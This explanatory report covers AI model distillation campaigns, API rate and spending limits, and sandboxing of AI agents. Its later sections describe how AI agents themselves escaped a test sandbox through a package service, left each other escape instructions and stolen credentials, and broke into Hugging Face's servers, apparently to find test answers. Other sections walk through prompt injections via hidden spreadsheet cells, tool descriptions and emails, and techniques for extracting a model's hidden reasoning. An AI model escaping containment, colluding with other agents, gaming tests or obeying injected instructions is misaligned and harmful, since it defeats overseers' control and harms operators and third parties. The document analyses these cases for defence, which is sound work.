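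Some copying involves no separate campaign of requests to the provider. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Moonshot reportedly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, returned Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. Those requests came from people doing ordinary work, so monitoring their content alone would have revealed little sign of copying.

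### How Anthropic says it found the campaigns

Unlike the content monitors described earlier, this method relies heavily on information outside the requests. Anthropic says it compared internet addresses, request metadata (technical details sent with a request) and signs of shared infrastructure. It also says other companies had in some cases seen the same actors. Accounts it linked to DeepSeek used the same payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns. In the Moonshot case, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

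Anthropic also looked at the content of prompts. One example it gives asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. A single request like this is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect these patterns, including requests meant to draw out the model's step-by-step reasoning.

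The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it. After Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Anthropic later matched the campaign's timing to MiniMax's public product plans.

Failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. At 1,000 requests a minute, the search would take about 12 minutes, so a rate limit alone would give the provider little time to react. A monitor that counted rejected requests across accounts would have recorded thousands of them.

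Resellers make links between accounts harder to interpret. In one February case, a network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Lawfare lists professors, students and hobbyists among the people who buy such access. Linking all of a reseller's accounts therefore produces one linkable group containing many access coalitions, and banning the group also cuts off people who weren't copying the model.

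Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

### Making the answers less useful

A provider that cannot stop attackers from collecting transcripts can try to make the transcripts less useful. Anthropic's models now summarise their internal reasoning, which leaves less in a stolen transcript for another model to learn from. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing the instructions and messages that come before the model's reasoning. Attackers had used such edits to make the model reveal that reasoning.

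Help Net Security reports that US agencies recommend responding to suspected accounts by reducing the depth of the reasoning, varying the style of the answers, or switching to a weaker model without telling the customer. This could spoil a training set built from the answers, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers, with no error message. The agencies' proposed warning signs include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits, but a company that runs overnight jobs might show both.

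Attackers may be more likely than a wrongly flagged customer to notice that a provider is deliberately degrading its answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that distillers already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures. A visible refusal or identity check seems fairer unless the provider is very sure that the user is a distiller.

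Toner (2026) warned a US Senate committee in April that some measures against distillation could be counterproductive, for instance by making American companies less competitive. She preferred measures, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse, that also help against other threats.

### Allegations, support and replies

The figures for exchanges and accounts come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. The company competes with the laboratories it accuses. It also supports restrictions on chip exports to China and cites the campaigns as a further argument for them. Its February and September reports include no replies from the accused companies.

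Other American organisations have made similar claims. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. It also reports that Google had documented attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini. The agencies' advisory, dated September 2026, names six Chinese companies: StepFun and five of the seven companies that Anthropic accuses in its September report. It is unclear how far the agencies relied on information from the American companies, so their advisory may not be independent confirmation.

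The advisory also has a problem with dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train two models, including R1, which came out in early 2025. But their list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025. This is a reason to be cautious about the details, though it doesn't disprove the accusation.

China's embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The embassy was replying on behalf of the government and did not address the account data. Fortune (2026) pointed to Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors over its alleged use of pirated books. The settlement may affect sympathy for the company but has no bearing on its counts.

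A court could test the evidence, but American companies have preferred lobbying to civil suits. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that they did so because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation (*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026).

### A few requests that cost a great deal

Someone who wants to run up an operator's costs needs far fewer requests than someone who wants to copy a model. Suppose a small company offers a public chatbot through an Anthropic account on the Start tier, and input costs $5 per million tokens. An attacker who can submit 200,000 tokens at a time costs the company a dollar per request, even if the answers are short. After 500 requests, the company reaches its monthly cap.

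With the request limit alone, an attacker could use up the $500 within 30 seconds. The limit of two million input tokens a minute extends this to 50 minutes, during which someone might notice. Long answers would shorten the time again. If output costs $25 per million tokens, an attacker who uses the full input and output allowances costs the company $20 a minute and uses up the $500 in 25 minutes.

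A token limit does not cap the bill exactly, because cached input is still billed, though at a lower price. In Anthropic's example, cached input does not count toward the limit, so a customer limited to two million tokens a minute can process ten million if 80% of its input is cached.

The spending cap limits the company's losses by taking its chatbot offline. API use pauses until the first day of the next month unless the company obtains a higher limit sooner, so an attack on the fifth of the month could cause weeks of disruption. Automatic retries do not help, because every request fails until access resumes. Google's spending limits cover a rolling ten-minute window, which should let a service recover soon after an attack ends. But a persistent attacker can still run up a large bill over a day, so the company also needs a longer-term cap.

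The provider sees only the chatbot company's account, so the company has to limit its own visitors. It can cap the length of inputs and answers and give each visitor a small token bucket. If it caps inputs at 4,000 tokens, the attacker needs 25,000 requests to do the damage that 500 did before. Visitors can still get around per-visitor limits by opening many accounts, but the company can choose limits that suit a chatbot instead of relying on ones meant for its whole business.

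With flat-rate subscriptions, by contrast, the provider bears the cost of heavy use, because a heavy user pays no more than a light one. The three agencies say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A spending cap has no effect on a flat-rate plan, so the provider needs to limit usage instead.

### Harm to legitimate customers

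An ordinary rate limit interrupts work even when it operates correctly. An agent that sends several requests at once may be refused even if its total for the minute is modest. Anthropic's gateway usually returns the number of seconds to wait, so well-written software can wait and continue automatically. If a program only displays an error, the employee using it may have to start again.

When users share a rate limit, one person's work can stop another's. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* states that its limits are not individual allowances, so an employee who has sent nothing else all day may find that her request fails because a colleague has started a large batch job in the same project. Anthropic's customers can prevent this by dividing their allowance between workspaces. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one workspace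 to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others.

A rate limit on an IP address can block everyone who shares it, including office colleagues who have sent no requests. In *Can someone clarify the rate limits for the Gemini 2.5 Flash Image*, a post on Google's developer forum, a paying customer describes being blocked for 15 minutes after about 200 requests, with an error message that gave his IP address as the reason. He had been sending about 60 requests a minute, so the block reduced his average to roughly 11 a minute. Google's documentation describes limits per project, and one customer's report doesn't establish where this block came from.

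Attackers can also use up a victim's quota. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim pays for the thief's requests, may lose access when those requests exhaust the quota, and could come under suspicion for them.

Tiers based on spending make established customers especially attractive targets, since anyone who steals their key also gets their higher limits. A key from an organisation on Anthropic's Scale tier could allow up to $200,000 of use in a month, compared with $500 on the Start tier. A separate spending limit on each workspace would reduce the loss and leave the organisation's other workspaces running.

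## Sandboxes for actions and what incidents show about them

An execution sandbox reduces the damage when a model has already followed a hostile instruction, much as a spending limit reduces the loss when a thief already has the key. Even a well-trained model needs this protection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but 100 adaptive attempts raised the rate to 5–6%.

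### How a sandbox limits damage

A sandbox combines several boundaries, which ordinary software enforces whatever the model has read:

- File limits give the agent only the folders it needs for a task, and can let it read files without changing or deleting them.
- A network allow-list names the addresses the agent may contact. A proxy, which is a program that all the agent's traffic passes through, refuses the rest.
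- Short-lived credentials expire with the session and permit only what the task requires.
- Resource caps limit computing time, memory and the number of calls, so a misled agent cannot run up a large bill or overload another system.
- Reversible actions let the user undo a change, for instance because the software kept a copy.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that file and network limits depend on each other. With open network access, a compromised agent could send out any secret file it can read. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and so bypass the network limit.

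Real credentials can stay outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, it submits code changes with a restricted stand-in credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that each change goes to the permitted part of the project and only then adds the real credential.

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that lets users undo an agent's actions. Patil and colleagues argued that people judge the result of an action more easily than the code that carries it out, so the software could let an agent act first and the user check afterwards. Before deleting an email, for example, the system could save a copy. But nobody can recall an email some time after sending it. For such actions, *GoEx* limits permissions in advance, for instance by letting an assistant read email but not send it.

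### One injected instruction and five boundaries

The employee from the earlier examples asks an agent to compare Northfield's new price list with last year's. The agent writes a short program and runs it in a sandbox. A hidden cell in the new list contains an instruction to find the company's payroll file and upload it to an outside address, and the model follows it.

| Boundary | How it could stop the upload | When it fails |
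|---|---|---|
| File limit | The sandbox contains only the two price lists | The payroll file is in the same folder |
| Network allow-list | The proxy refuses to connect to the thief's server | The thief has an account with an approved service |
| Credentials | The agent can log in only to the company's own storage | The hidden cell supplies the thief's key, and the proxy doesn't check whose key it is |
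| Resource cap | The proxy stops very large uploads | The payroll file is small |
| Undo | It can't, because nobody can take back a copied file | Always |

The file limit protects the payroll file best because it works wherever the thief tries to send the data. It can't protect the price lists, which the agent needs for its task, so only the network and credential checks can stop the thief from getting them. File limits also vary in strictness. The standard sandbox for Claude Code on a user's own computer lets the agent read files outside the project but not change them, so stopping a leak depends on the network limit.

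As with the fixed plans described earlier, none of these boundaries stops the hidden cell from making the agent report false prices.

### Hiding forbidden tools from the model

Some agents, such as one that issues refunds, act mainly through tools. Operators often rely on the prompt to tell these agents which tools they may use. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared this approach with a proxy that hides the forbidden tools. The experiment used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents find and call tools.

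When an agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those the agent's role permits. It checks the role again at each call, so a call to a hidden tool fails even if an injection supplied the tool's name.

Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Without the proxy, the model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from. The table shows how often it chose a forbidden one.

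| Model | No guidance | Written list of permitted tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model cannot call a tool that the proxy blocks. The other figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. In the tests without guidance, nobody had told the models which tools were forbidden, although according to the paper's abstract they chose these tools despite explicit instructions. The experiment also forced the models to call a tool every time, so they couldn't refuse.

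In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline to call a tool. With the written list, Haiku made no call for 99 of 100 requests that its permitted tools could not fulfil, while Llama made no call for 13. These requests differ from the 200 attack tasks, but Haiku's result suggests that forcing it to choose a tool considerably raised its rate of forbidden calls.

The proxy keeps an agent within its role but doesn't make it choose tools well. Llama still called a tool for 71 of the 100 impossible requests when it could see only permitted tools. On 140 ordinary requests, the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% with the written list to 82.1%, but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Uppala attributes such differences to the change in visible tools and reports that the proxy never refused a permitted call. The proxy typically added about 1.5 milliseconds of delay on a single test machine.

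The figure of zero also leaves out several routes of attack. Anyone who steals the key that signs the agents' identity tokens can claim a different role. An attacker who controls the tool registry can insert malicious descriptions, and an agent can pass a task to another agent with wider permissions. The proxy doesn't prevent the misuse of a permitted tool either, so a payments agent could still refund the wrong customer.

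### Checking the descriptions of tools

A model reads tool descriptions to decide which tool to call and what to send it, so a malicious description can influence both. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose description includes a request for relevant user context "for accuracy". The model may then send private details along with a question about the weather. An attacker can also change the description after the operator has approved the tool.

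The defence has three layers. A digital signature shows whether anyone has changed a tool description since its approval. A second language model checks the description for suspicious wording before it reaches the main model, and fixed rules block explicit risky patterns while the agent is running. The table compares the layers in a test with altered tool descriptions.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls blocked |
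|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | 41.2% | 6.5% |
| Signatures | 47.0% | 8.2% |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 12.9% |
| Second language model | 63.6% | 18.8% |
| All three layers | 72.2% | 21.6% |

These figures are approximate, since the paper elsewhere gives false block rates of 21.8% for the full defence and 28.2% for the second language model alone. The full defence also reduced the share of completed tasks from 93.5% to 78.4%, but this share and the false block rate add up to exactly 100% in every configuration, so they appear to measure the same effect. The average response time rose from 4.83 to 6.45 seconds.

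A defence that blocks more than a fifth of harmless calls and still misses 28% of attacks is a poor substitute for removing permissions. Most of the false blocks come from judging the wording of descriptions, which causes the same over-defence as in text filters. Signatures add much less overhead, but they cannot detect a description that was already malicious when the operator approved it. They also cover only the description, so they miss cases where a tool on someone else's server changes its behaviour but not its text. An operator could therefore hide every tool that a role doesn't need and check the descriptions of the few that remain.

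### What sandboxing costs users

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) rates defences against prompt injection by how much they restrict users and how much work they require.

| Defence | Effect on usability | Effort to deploy | Effort to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action sandboxing | High | High | Low |
| User confirmation | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Access only to necessary tools | Medium | High | Medium |

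The ratings are judgments, not measurements, and they depend on the definitions. A defence has a high effect on usability if it puts hard limits on what the system can do, and a medium effect if it only adds steps or delays. A sandbox therefore gets the worst rating even if its users rarely notice the limits.

Anthropic, by contrast, reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. A developer who used to approve 50 actions a day would now see about eight requests, because the agent can work freely inside the sandbox and asks only when it needs something outside. This figure does not count legitimate work that the sandbox prevented, which is the drawback that Brodt and colleagues have in mind.

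Showing users fewer permission prompts may also make them safer by reducing approval fatigue, which the CaMeL paper warns about. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and says that the more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each one.

Users may have read the prompts carefully and still approved 93% of them, since most presumably concern harmless commands. A tester could check whether users read the prompts by inserting harmful requests and counting how many users refuse them. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often, so they may have changed how they supervise it.

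Anthropic chose a stricter sandbox for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because some users can't judge whether a command is safe, even if they read it carefully. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has selected.

In the first version of the stricter design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the user-facing part outside and kept the code inside. Customers' security software still can't inspect the virtual machine, so administrators have to retrieve event logs afterwards. These problems support the high rating for deployment effort.

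Claude Code also has a mode in which a classifier approves commands in place of the user. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends the mode as an additional layer inside a sandbox.

Neither approvals nor classifiers help much when the user unknowingly gives a harmful instruction. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Its defences are meant to detect actions that conflict with the user's wishes, but this instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on outgoing traffic and file access would have stopped the leak.

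### Leaks through approved services

A network limit does not stop data theft if the data can leave through a service on the allow-list. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a vulnerability of that name in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot disclose internal data without the user clicking anything. Copilot's injection filter and its removal of suspicious links both failed, and the allow-list did not stop the data from leaving through an approved Microsoft service.

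The firm Aim Security discovered the flaw and demonstrated it in a controlled test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed its service before the details became public and knew of no attack on customers. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores measure what the flaw made possible, not how often anyone used it.

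Claude Cowork had a similar gap. Its allow-list had to include Anthropic's own API, since the product cannot work without it. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could supply an attacker's API key and get the agent to upload other files to the attacker's account. The proxy checked the destination but not the account, so Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the token issued to that session.

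Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there. Even a short allow-list can therefore permit a lot. If an approved address accepts uploads from any customer, an attacker can send stolen data there, even if a trusted company runs the address.

A boundary can also take effect too late. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a downloaded project could run an attacker's command before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic received reports of three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and changed Claude Code to read these settings only after the user consents.

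### OpenAI's test environment

The most harmful of these failures involved no outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that had internet access. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it send requests to the internet for them.

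No separate control stopped Artifactory from carrying the agents' traffic to the internet, and many test runs shared one Artifactory credential. Agents that were meant to work separately used Artifactory to leave each other messages, including stolen credentials and instructions for getting out of the sandbox.

The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, apparently to look for answers to their tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. They gained administrator access to a group of research servers at OpenAI as well. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

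In late May, an internal team had already noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to one of the tests, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to stop. After the agents' activity took Artifactory down on 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents reached the internet through another flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

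Once it understood the incident, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing network access from this environment. It also required a small virtual machine for every workload and removed Artifactory. It has since built more network controls so that one compromised service should not by itself open a route to the internet. OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or tests. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

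OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened.

Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents had not needed access to a caching proxy. OpenAI says some tasks required software packages or web pages. An operator could instead install a fixed set of packages before each test, which would remove the route through the proxy but also prevent the agent from installing anything else.

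OpenAI concludes that each protection needs several independent controls. If three boundaries each fail against one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three depend on the same package service, an attacker who takes over that service gets past them together, and the rate rises to one in ten.

The incident also qualifies Anthropic's advice to be cautious with custom components. Anthropic based that advice on its own failures, in which established isolation software held but additions it had built, such as the Cowork proxy, failed. Artifactory was an established product from another company, but OpenAI had relied on it to separate agents from the internet while giving it access to both. Its long use as a package service was therefore little assurance that it could withstand the agents.

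### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports seldom cover attacks that a sandbox stopped, so the leaks through approved services could be a few failures in ten attempts or in ten million. The reports also don't show whether virtual machines fail less often than lighter sandboxes, because they don't include the number of attacks on each kind.

The published cases also leave out some failures. Anthropic warns that after a poisoned tool result has led an agent to leak data, the log may show only a successful, authorised call. The published cases come from researchers who examined well-known products, companies that tested their own, and one break-in large enough for the victim to notice, so quiet leaks from a small company's assistant would probably not appear among them.

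A report also can't establish that the repair was sufficient. OpenAI had closed the known holes in Artifactory before the agents found another, and a report written on 7 July would have described the fix as complete.

Willison (2026) complains that companies rarely document their sandboxing products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products. He praises Anthropic's account of its sandboxing as an exception. Customers can use such an account to look for gaps, but it does not measure how much protection the sandbox provides. A controlled experiment could measure this, but Anthropic reports no runs of its February exercise with the file and network limits in place.
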